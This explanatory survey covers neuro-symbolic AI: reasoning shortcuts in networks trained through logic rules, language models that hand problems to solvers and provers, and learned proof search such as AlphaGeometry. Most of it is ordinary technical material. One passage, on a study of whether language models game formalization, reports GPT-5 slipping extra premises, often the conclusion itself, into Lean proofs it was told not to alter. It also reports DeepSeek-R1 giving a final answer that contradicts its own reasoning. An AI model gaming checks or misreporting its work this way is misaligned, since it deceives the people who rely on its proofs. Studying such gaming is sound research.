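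The theorem shows that such a network exists, not that training will find it, and it assumes a network that can represent any function. Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth had obtained a more favourable result in 2023 for networks that read each item separately with the same weights. It requires that repeating a concept in every position give a different label for each concept. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different, but XOR does not because 0,0 and 1,1 both give 0. When the condition holds for k items, the concept error is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error. For sums of two digits, a 1% label error therefore allows a concept error of up to about 10%, times a constant.

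In the complete digit-addition task, a network that reads each digit separately can get every sum right only by recognizing the digits correctly. DeepProbLog's success on this standard demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of training would teach a network the right concepts in other tasks.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) explains shortcuts as symmetries of the rules, which are ways of swapping concept names that keep every rule true. Suppose a network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules are n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Swapping the names 1 and 2 leaves both sums unchanged. In all, eight assignments fit, because either rule can take the pair 0 and 3, and each pair can go in either order.

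An obvious check is to try swapping every pair of names. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient to show that only one assignment fits. Suppose that three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and that each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. Swapping two names never turns one of these assignments into another, but rotating all three names does.

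The number of labels needed depends on the kind of symmetry. In the rotation example, correctly labeling any one output determines the rest. The addition example needs two labels. Learning that n₀ is 0 leaves (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3), and the label for n₁ distinguishes them. With r concepts and k shortcuts, the minimum number of labels is log_r(k + 1), rounded up. The maximum is one label for each output on which the valid assignments disagree.

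Takemura and colleagues use a solver to look for a second assignment of concepts to the network's outputs that satisfies the rules. If there is none, the task has no shortcuts of this kind. Otherwise, their repair program fixes the name of an output that the second assignment gets wrong and searches again. In general, checking that no shortcut exists is as hard as proving that a set of clauses has no solution, so it may not be feasible for large tasks. The theory also assumes that outputs and concepts match one to one, so it covers a network that swaps pedestrians with red lights but not one that merges them. The search program can also look for merged concepts.

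### Extra labels, extra tasks and redrawn images

The most direct remedy is to label concepts as well as final answers. This takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and misclassify the others. The BDD-OIA dataset has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow about two million combinations.

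Training on several tasks at once requires more labels, but only for the answers. Suppose that in the earlier example, with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network must also learn whether the first digit is larger. This excludes the wrong reading given earlier, which turned 3 and 2 into 1 and 4, but still allows one that turns 4 and 5 into 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 into 4 and 1. Learning the product along with the sum, instead of the comparison, also allows a wrong reading. Neither operation depends on the order of the digits, so the network can swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 and still get the right sums and products. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken in stating that these two tasks leave only the correct reading. Adding the comparison to both would exclude the swapped reading too. Such symmetries are easy to overlook even in a task with four digits, which is a good reason to check for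 them with a solver.

Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network redraws each image from the concepts the first network reports, and training penalises the difference between the two images. If the first network reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the second receives the same concept for both and cannot redraw them reliably. But if the first network only swaps 0 and 1, the second can learn to draw a 0 for every "1", so reconstruction does not prevent consistent swaps. Entropy regularisation, which also needs no labels, rewards a network for using all the concepts about equally often over a batch. This discourages merging different digits into one concept, but it does not prevent swaps either.

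*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition that uses only some pairs of digits, so shortcuts remain. The table gives the F1 score for the digits, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
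| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Entropy and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one label per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Without a remedy, all three tools misread almost every digit. Reconstruction alone hardly helped, although Marconato and colleagues credit it with preventing shortcuts on digit addition. The results may differ because the network sees different pairs of digits. Adding reconstruction to the labels raised the score for semantic loss from 0.22 to 0.46 but did not help the other two tools. Combining entropy with labels worked for two of the tools, presumably because the labels taught the network the correct names of some digits while the entropy term kept the other digits distinct.

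### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes were the only remedy in the comparison that worked for all three tools. The network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype of a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. The closer a new image's vector is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes. Suppose the squared distances to the prototypes of 3, 5 and 8 are 1, 2 and 4. Scaling e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻⁴ to add up to one gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. When the rules correct a wrong sum, they move the image's vector mostly in relation to the prototypes it is already near. In an ordinary network, the rules could push an unlabelled image towards any digit that makes the sum correct.

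With prototypes and ten labelled images, one for each digit, DeepProbLog's F1 score on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 0.04 to 0.96. An ordinary network trained first on the same ten images and more than 150 altered copies brought the score to 0.55, so the labels and copies account for a little over half of the improvement. On Kand-Logic, a set of pictures of coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 0.25 to 0.94, but the ordinary network with altered copies reached 0.91. When two of the concepts had no labelled example, the score with prototypes was only 0.42.

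The large gains held only on the small synthetic benchmarks, and driving images proved much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images from BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts (2,646 labels), and the F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15. They describe this as a significant improvement, and by a separate measure the network merged far fewer concepts, but at 0.16 the concept labels are still mostly wrong. The theory behind the method assumes that images of the same concept form a distinct cluster, which is plausible for handwritten digits and plain shapes but much less so for something like an obstacle in a street scene.

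### Disagreement as a warning

One way to look for shortcuts without removing them is to train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. In the XOR task, half the networks might read the digits correctly and half might swap 0 and 1. For an image pair 0,1, averaging their predictions then gives "0,1" and "1,0" a probability of 0.5 each. This split shows that the concepts are uncertain, even though the label is certain because both pairs have an XOR of 1.

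This works only if the program keeps the probabilities of whole combinations of bits. If it stores each bit as 50% likely to be 1 and treats the two as independent, their XOR is also 50% likely to be 1, and the system can no longer determine the right answer. Many neuro-symbolic tools make this independence assumption, so training favours confident concept predictions even when uncertainty is warranted.

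BEARS, which Emanuele Marconato and colleagues published in 2024, uses such a group of networks. It requires additional training but helps identify which concepts to distrust or label next. Disagreement among the networks is good evidence of a shortcut, but a shortcut can go undetected if they all learn the same wrong interpretation of a concept.

### Rules in a matrix

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026), Takemura and Inoue argue that how a tool connects rules to a network also matters. Their method writes all the rules into one matrix, where each column stands for a statement or its denial. A rule that must not be broken produces a "violation" statement, and training pushes that statement's truth value towards zero.

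In one test, the training data contain no labelled 6s, so the network has to learn the digit from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. If the network gives the turned image 0.8 for "9" and the original 0.1 for "6", the violation of the rule has a truth value of 0.8 + (1 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.7. The network can reduce this value by raising its score for "6", as intended. It can also do so by never calling a turned image a 9, which satisfies the rule without teaching the network anything about 6s.

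DeepProbLog, semantic loss and NeurASP (a system that calls a logic solver during training) recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, an older logic programming system, recognised 97.7%. On USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised only 42.4%. The formula for the violation weights the good and bad ways of reducing it equally, so the formula alone does not explain why the method usually found the good one.

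The other main test, MNIST-Half, uses only the digits 0 to 4. The original four rules are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine how 0 and 1 must be read, but a model can satisfy the other two while reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Takemura and Inoue added 0 + 2 = 2, and later 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table gives the percentage of digits read correctly.

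| Method | 4 rules | 5 rules | 7 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, valid pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general rule of addition | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With four rules, the matrix method scored about as well as a network that takes the shortcut of reading 0 and 1 correctly and 2, 3 and 4 wrongly. The fifth rule determines the reading of 2, and therefore of 3 and 4. Once it is added, only the correct reading satisfies the rules, and the remaining errors are failures of training, which counting shortcuts cannot predict.

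The comparison has weaknesses. In Takemura and Inoue's printed encoding, a sum of 5 counts as a violation unless the network reads exactly 2 and 3, which comes close to labelling the images. With five rules, the version of NeurASP with listed pairs scored more than twice as high as the other version, which suggests that this matters. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is also far below random guessing and hard to reconcile with its good results on sums modulo k in the same paper, so it may reflect the set-up. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that they tested only propositional rules on handwritten digits.

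### When the explanation names the wrong thing

Shortcuts can make an explanation wrong even when the decision is right. In the driving example, the car stops for a pedestrian, but its reasoner derives the decision from a red light that is not in the image. The derivation is valid, because the rules do require stopping at a red light, but it misdescribes what the network detected.

Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer who wants to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians may use a trained network to define "pedestrian". If the network has learned a shortcut, the proof can be correct but apply to something other than pedestrians.

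A system's solver can show from the rules alone that "pedestrian" and "red light" are interchangeable, so any explanation using either word is open to doubt. Because both meanings satisfy every rule, finding out which one the network has learned takes evidence from outside the rules, such as labelled images or an examination of the network's activations.

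## Language models that hand problems to a solver, 2022 to 2026

In DeepProbLog and similar tools, people write the rules and a network supplies only the facts. A large language model can supply both by translating a problem from ordinary English into formulas for a solver or theorem prover. Nobody has to train the model through the rules, because it has already learned the usual meaning of words like "download" from its training text. The hard part is then autoformalisation, which means automatically translating ordinary language into formal logic or a proof language. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), early autoformalisation programs relied on hand-written rules or accepted only restricted forms of English.

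The main alternative to using a solver is chain-of-thought prompting, which became popular in 2022. The model writes intermediate steps in English before it answers, and no separate program checks them.

### From English to a verdict

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) includes an example problem that GPT-4 translated into first-order logic. The problem is to decide whether the television series "Black Mirror" is popular, given some facts about a viewer called Karen.

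| Premise | GPT-4's formula |
|---|---|
| "Stranger Things" is a popular Netflix show. | NetflixShow(strangerThings) ∧ Popular(strangerThings) |
| Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show. | ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x)) |
| She downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. | ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x)) |
| "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that she does not download. | NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror) |
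| She shares every Netflix show she binge-watches with Lisa. | ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) → Share(karen, x, lisa)) |

The model also translates the question, as Popular(blackMirror). The formulas then go to Prover9, a theorem prover that uses resolution. Denying that "Black Mirror" is popular leads to no contradiction, so the prover cannot show that the statement is true. Assuming that it is popular does lead to one:

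1. "Black Mirror" is a popular Netflix show, so by the second formula Karen binge-watches it.
2. By the third formula, she downloads it.
3. By the fourth formula, she does not download it.

The statement is therefore false. If neither assumption had led to a contradiction, the verdict would have been "uncertain".

The verdict is correct, but the third formula is not quite right. It applies to everything Karen might download, whereas the English sentence is only about Netflix shows. If the puzzle added that Karen had downloaded a weather app, the prover would derive that the app was a Netflix show. A better translation is ∀x (NetflixShow(x) → (BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))). Both versions give the same answer to the question about "Black Mirror", so checking that answer doesn't reveal the mistake.

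### Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM

Three research groups published versions of this design in 2023. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used the same prover that Logic-LM used for first-order problems, and *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the SMT solver Z3. The systems handle failed translations differently.

| System | Translates into | Reasoner | If the reasoner reports an error |
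|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | One of four formats, depending on the type of problem | Pyke (chains of rules), Prover9 (first-order logic), python-constraint (ordering puzzles) or Z3 (law-school admission questions) | The model receives the error message and tries again |
| LINC | First-order logic | Prover9 | The program drops that translation and takes a majority vote among the rest of ten |
| SatLM | Constraints in the syntax of the Python programming language | Z3 | The program gives no answer |

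Each of the three groups compared its system with chain-of-thought prompting of the same model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The results are from 2023, and the models are now several generations old.

| System and model | Test | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | PrOntoQA (computer-generated deductions) | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | ProofWriter (computer-generated deductions) | 68.1 | 79.7 |
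| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | AR-LSAT (law-school admission questions) | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | GSM-SYS (word problems with several equations) | 46.5 | 69.4 |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | LSAT (law-school admission questions) | 23.5 | 35.0 |
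| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | ProofWriter | 80.1 | 99.7 |

The solver usually helped, but the gain depended on the test and the model. With GPT-3.5, Pan and colleagues reported a relative improvement of 18.4% over chain of thought, with average accuracy rising nine percentage points, from 52% to 61%. With GPT-4, the average gain was only five points, and the solver made results much worse on PrOntoQA. LINC scored slightly below chain of thought on FOLIO, though the difference was not statistically significant, and beat it by 26 points on ProofWriter.

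Some of Logic-LM's correct answers also came from chain of thought, which the program used when a translation would not run. On AR-LSAT, Z3 could run only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations, and 60% of the resulting answers were correct. The solver therefore accounted for about 20 percentage points of Logic-LM's 43% accuracy, and chain of thought accounted for the rest.

The scores in the table don't include Logic-LM's repairs. On FOLIO, when GPT-4 revised its formulas using error messages, the share that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on the formulas that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. Prover9 can report that a variable has no quantifier, but it can't detect that GPT-4 confused "above" with "below", as happened in one of the ordering puzzles, because the resulting formula is grammatical.

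SatLM also abstains when Z3 finds that the constraints have no solution, as with x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, or many solutions, as with x = y + 1 and x > 0. Either result suggests that the model mistranslated a problem that should have exactly one answer. On GSM-SYS, SatLM answered 90% of the questions and got 77% of those right. When the model instead wrote an ordinary program that calculated the answer step by step, it answered 96% but got only 45% of those right.

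### A sound proof from the wrong premises

A solver guarantees only that its conclusion follows from the formulas it receives. If a model translates each premise correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability that it translates all ten premises of a problem correctly is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. For 19 premises, about the average in the ProofWriter problems that Olausson and colleagues used, the probability is 0.56. An error is harmless if the deduction doesn't use the faulty premise, and some errors, like the one about Karen's downloads, matter only for certain questions. LINC answered 98.3% of the ProofWriter problems correctly with GPT-4, so nearly all its translations must have been good enough, but those problems use short, computer-generated sentences, which are much easier to translate than contracts and laws.

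Translations often leave something out. In one LINC example, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read "Walden". GPT-4 translated both sentences but did not add that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge. In another, the translation used a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician, for three facts about a man, so the prover could not derive that he was German. Omissions like these make a system answer "uncertain" more often. On FOLIO, LINC did so 57% of the time, compared with 41% for chain of thought. Its "true" and "false" answers were correct more often (93% against 81%), but it correctly identified fewer of the statements that were true or false (60% against 75%).

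*Know Your Limits* (2026) describes the same trade-off in legal reasoning. Language models scored higher than the solver because they used assumptions that the legal text did not state. The solver classified many of the same conclusions as neutral, meaning neither implied nor contradicted. The better behaviour depends on the use. A lawyer may want to know that a conclusion needs an extra assumption, but a system will be of little help if it cannot make obvious assumptions, such as that Harry is a person.

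Adding a premise is more dangerous than losing one, because it can make a false conclusion provable. The worst case is a contradiction, since in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement. A solver can guard against this by first checking whether the premises can all be true together. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as proved only if the premises pass this check and adding the claim's denial then produces a contradiction. This rules out proofs from contradictory premises, but consistent premises can still misrepresent the text. *Know Your Limits* and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) identify translation as the main bottleneck in such systems.

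### What newer models changed

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on several kinds of problem. The solver helped most with zebra puzzles, which give clues about a row of houses and ask for the owner, pet and colour of each. With six houses and six features, there are 720⁶, or about 10¹⁷, possible arrangements. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of the puzzles by chain of thought. It solved 71.7% when it saw one worked example and then translated the clues into Python constraints for a solver. Without the example it solved 38.1%, so much of the gain depended on showing the model how to state a clue as a constraint.

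Translating problems for a solver lowered accuracy when the reasoning was short but depended on unstated knowledge. On EntailmentBank, a collection of deductions from school science, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain of thought and 27.4% when it wrote its premises in Prolog, a logic programming language. Chain of thought also did better on GSM8K, a set of ordinary arithmetic word problems, scoring 94.6% against 87.7% for a Python solver with no worked example.

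*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Unlike the earlier GPT-4o, both models produce long hidden reasoning before they answer. They had to write the premises, the conclusion and a proof in Lean, whose kernel then checked the proof. When each model did all of this in one pass, 95% to 99% of its files passed Lean's checks. Of the files that passed, 85% to 87% had the correct answer on FOLIO and 70% to 72% on a second dataset.

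Kim and colleagues tested whether the models would distort a translation to make a proof succeed. They asked the models to prove each conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. A faithful translation of consistent premises allows at most one of these proofs. Both succeeded for only 3% to 5% of the FOLIO problems, and faults in the dataset explained most of those cases. The models usually reported failure instead of distorting the translation.

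The model was supposed to write the premises and the conclusion in the first stage, then prove the conclusion in the second without changing either. Splitting the work this way unexpectedly led GPT-5 to add premises in the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these, and in 59 the added premise was the conclusion itself. A program can find such additions by comparing the files from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed its premises, but it mistranslated some of them in the first stage, which a comparison cannot detect. In one problem, a premise gave the place where somebody had won, and the conclusion named the event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as if it named the event too, which made it identical to the conclusion.

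In another case, DeepSeek-R1 used the predicate Adores to translate a question about a design "by Max", as though Max admired the design. Its written reasoning included this interpretation and concluded "uncertain", but its final answer was "true". The correct answer was "false". Kim and colleagues used a second language model to judge the translations, and it missed the change of meaning.

Ganguly and colleagues trained models to use the Z3 solver better. The models write a program in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, run it, read the result and revise the program if necessary. The training examples came from attempts that reached the right answer with a program that ran and represented the problem in some detail. On 7,254 problems from 37 tests, training raised the accuracy of a model with four billion parameters (adjustable weights) from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of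 problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. A model with 27 billion parameters was already at 99.1% before training and reached 99.5% after it.

The scores are high, but every model in the comparison could call Z3, so the results do not show how much Z3 contributed. The tests also include trivia, medical questions and everyday common sense, which require the model to supply facts from memory. Z3 can check what follows from those facts but not whether they are true.

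### Checks on the translation

One simple check is to translate a problem several times and take a vote. If each complete translation is right 74% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of three translations are right about 83% of the time. SatLM's accuracy on GSM-SYS rose from 69.4% to 80.9% with a vote over 40 samples. But the samples come from the same model, so if it usually mistranslates a phrase, most of them will contain the same mistake. Repeated sampling and extra solver calls also take more computation, as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) acknowledges.

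A solver can make it easier to choose between conflicting translations. CLOVER, one of several methods that *FOL-Proof* (2026) reviews, uses a SAT solver to find a situation in which one candidate formula is true and another is false. A language model still makes the final decision about which candidate fits the text. For the two versions of the rule about Karen's downloads, one such situation is that she downloads a weather app. Deciding whether the English sentence allows that is much easier than comparing two lines of symbols.

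*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) checks a formula by translating it back into English, translating that English into a second formula, and using a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the method tries to locate and repair the error. The researchers tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on rules from the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. After repairs, the rules that still failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. Failing the test is therefore a useful warning, but passing it is weaker evidence, because both formulas can contain the same error. If a law specifies 10 metres but the first formula uses 100, an accurate translation back into English will also give 100 metres, and so will the second formula, so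 the two will match. Somebody therefore also has to compare the new English sentence with the original.

When the same rules apply to many questions, people can check their translation into logic once. Amazon Web Services has offered a commercial service that works this way since August 2025, as part of its AI platform Bedrock. A customer uploads a policy, such as a company's rules on parental leave. A language model drafts variables and logical rules from it, and the customer can correct and test them. The service then translates a chatbot's answers into the same variables and checks them against the rules.

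Amazon advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%" for these checks, which is its own best-case figure. Research on the method gives some reason for caution, though it does not test Amazon's product. *Know Your Limits* reports that models' translations of legal text remained incomplete or wrong even when the prompts told them to state their assumptions. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes translating language models' output directly into SMT-LIB as largely unexplored. Human approval also covers only the rules. An employee may have approved the rule that parental leave requires a year of service, but a language model is still used to judge, in each new conversation, whether "I started last spring" satisfies that rule.

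### Scale or explicit logic

Researchers disagree about whether these designs have a future. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that larger models and more computation are not enough, citing large models' continuing problems with reliable symbolic reasoning. They consider neuro-symbolic systems the most promising route to robust reasoning, especially where people need structured knowledge, explanations and trustworthy results.

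The best-known argument against this approach is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. By this reasoning, a separate logic module will help only until general learning makes it unnecessary.

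Sutton's essay applies more strongly to some parts of these systems than to others. Logic-LM's four formats, each matched by hand to a type of problem, are the kind of built-in knowledge he criticised. A SAT solver, however, performs general search and contains no knowledge about houses or television series. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from more computation.

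Removing the solver is a more direct test, which Ye and colleagues ran on SatLM in 2023. The model still translated each problem into constraints, but then had to solve them itself, either by chain of thought or by answering immediately.

| Who solves the constraints | GSM-SYS | GSM8K | CLUTRR (family relationships) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| The model, by chain of thought | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
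| The model, immediately | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |

The solver clearly improved accuracy with those models. Olausson and colleagues likewise found that writing the formulas without calling Prover9 had no apparent benefit over answering immediately.

Later reasoning models have narrowed this gap considerably. In 2025 Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, who designed the zebra puzzles that He and Wang used, reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 81% of them by reasoning in text, more than GPT-4o solved with a solver. But o1's accuracy fell to 42.5% on the largest puzzles. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language, without a proof assistant.

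Scale has improved translation as well. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no special training for the task, produced better formal translations than four leading open models, though the paper's own specialised model did better still. Accuracy results since 2023 favour Sutton's side more than Belle and Marcus's, except on problems that need a very large search. But better translation also makes solvers more useful, so progress in learning partly supports the case for explicit logic too.

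Whether a solver saves computation depends on the problem. In a zebra puzzle, it can replace many pages of trial and error and let a cheap model compete with an expensive one. CodeLlama-13B, a small model from 2023, solved 35.2% of He and Wang's puzzles with a solver, more than GPT-4o solved by chain of thought. For a short question, translating it for the solver is extra work. Even with Ganguly and colleagues' trained four-billion-parameter model, an attempt took an average of 2.5 calls to Z3 and about 12,700 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Sampling 40 translations multiplies the computation further.

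Larger language models still do not provide the guarantee that a solver does. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes symbolic notation in its own reasoning and calls no solver. No program verifies the steps, though the result may look like a formal deduction. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, its output does not show which answers are wrong. With a solver, a wrong answer must come from a faulty formula or, rarely, a bug in the solver, so a person knows where to look for the error.

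In the "Black Mirror" example, Prover9's output does not show why GPT-4 wrote the faulty third formula. But anyone who notices the mistake can correct it and run the prover again, and every new conclusion will follow from the corrected formulas. Correcting one sentence in a chain of thought does not ensure that the later sentences follow logically.

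## Learned search for proofs that a machine can check, 2020 to 2026

After a language model translates a problem into formal language, a solver like Z3 or a prover like Prover9 does all the searching. This is enough for zebra puzzles, but most olympiad problems need an idea that isn't in the problem statement, such as an extra point in a diagram, and there are infinitely many ideas to try. Since 2020, researchers have built provers in which a neural network suggests such steps and a formal system checks them. These provers have solved harder problems than any other combination of neural networks and formal systems so far.

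### A proof state and a tactic

A proof in Lean moves through a series of proof states. Each state lists the available facts and, after the symbol ⊢, the current goal. A tactic is a command that replaces the goal with simpler ones or completes it. In 2022 OpenAI gave an example from an American school competition: show that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n! is a perfect square for every whole number n from 9 upwards. (The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 4! = 24.) With slightly simplified notation, the proof starts in this state:

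```
n : ℕ
h0 : 9 ≤ n
⊢ ∃ x : ℕ, x² = ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n!
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the task is to find a whole number x with the right square. OpenAI's model proposed the tactic `use n + 1`, which produced this state:

```
n : ℕ
h0 : 9 ≤ n
⊢ (n + 1)² = ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n!
```

The remaining step is to divide by n!, which leaves (n + 2)(n + 1) − (n + 1) = (n + 1)². Two standard tactics confirm this equality.

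The network had to generate n + 1 itself. If it had proposed n + 2, Lean would have accepted the tactic, but the new goal would have been false, so no further tactic could have completed the proof. Bad guesses like this waste time but cannot produce a false theorem.

Some tactics are small solvers, such as `nlinarith`, which tries to prove an inequality by multiplying and adding known ones. OpenAI's model used it in a one-line proof of an inequality about the sides a, b and c of a triangle, from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model supplied the facts that the squares of b − a, c − b and c − a cannot be negative, and `nlinarith` combined them to complete the proof.

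### Learning from accepted proofs

In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-f on proofs that people had written in Metamath, another formal language. Such proofs were scarce, so OpenAI's 2022 prover produced more of its own training data:

1. The researchers collected formal statements of varying difficulty, without proofs.
2. The model searched for proofs by proposing tactics, which Lean ran.
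3. The researchers retrained the model on the proofs it had found.
4. The improved model tried again and could prove harder statements.

After eight rounds, the prover solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a collection of formal problems at the level of school olympiads. The previous best was 29.3%. The training statements had to vary in difficulty, because a model that cannot prove any of them has nothing to learn from. Go programs avoid this problem by playing against themselves, so they always have an opponent of about their own strength. A prover has no opponent, so OpenAI used the easier statements as a substitute.

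OpenAI wrote that its prover was still very far from the best students. The miniF2F benchmark has since stopped being useful for comparing the strongest systems. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*, the French company Mistral reports that its free model Leanstral 1.5 solves every problem in it.

### AlphaGeometry and the missing point

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, described AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system in which the network only proposes new points for the diagram and a symbolic engine makes all the deductions. They illustrate it with the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, so that if AB = AC in a triangle ABC, then ∠ABC = ∠ACB.

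1. The engine applies its rules to AB = AC until nothing new follows. It has not reached the goal.
2. The language model proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes with two new facts, that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. They are therefore congruent, so ∠ABD = ∠ACD.
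5. Because D lies on BC, these are the angles ∠ABC and ∠ACB, and the proof is complete.

If the engine had failed again, the model would have generated another point, for up to 16 rounds. Whether a construction helps depends on the engine's rules. The Greek mathematician Pappus proved the same theorem without an extra point, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image.

The engine has two parts that take turns. One applies geometric rules, such as the rule about congruent triangles. The other treats relations between angles, lengths and ratios as simultaneous equations. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because these rearrange to a + c = 2b and a + c = 2d.

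AlphaGeometry learned to suggest points without any human proofs. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the engine deduced what followed from each. The program then traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. For example, a random diagram might contain an isosceles triangle ABC and the midpoint D of its base, from which the engine derives that the base angles are equal. The conclusion mentions only A, B and C, but its derivation uses D. The program therefore moves D from the problem to the proof, which creates an example of a useful extra point. In 72 hours on 100,000 processors, this process produced 100 million distinct theorems, 9 million of which needed at least one such point. The network was small, with about 151 million parameters.

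Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in English | 0 |
| Wu's method (algebra on coordinates), the previous best | 10 |
| The engine alone | 14 |
| The engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine with points suggested by hand-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

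The engine alone could therefore solve more than half of the 25 problems that AlphaGeometry solved. The specialised language model added 11, while GPT-4, a general model used in its place, added only one. The full search kept up to 512 candidate constructions at a time, using four graphics processors per problem and 10,000 ordinary processors shared among all 30 problems. With only eight candidates, it still solved 21.

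People had to translate the problems into the engine's language, which could express only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems. For one problem from 2004, AlphaGeometry found that the proof did not need one of the premises, which gave a theorem more general than the translated problem. The original problem also required a certain point to lie between two others, but the translation omitted this requirement and the general theorem does not guarantee it.

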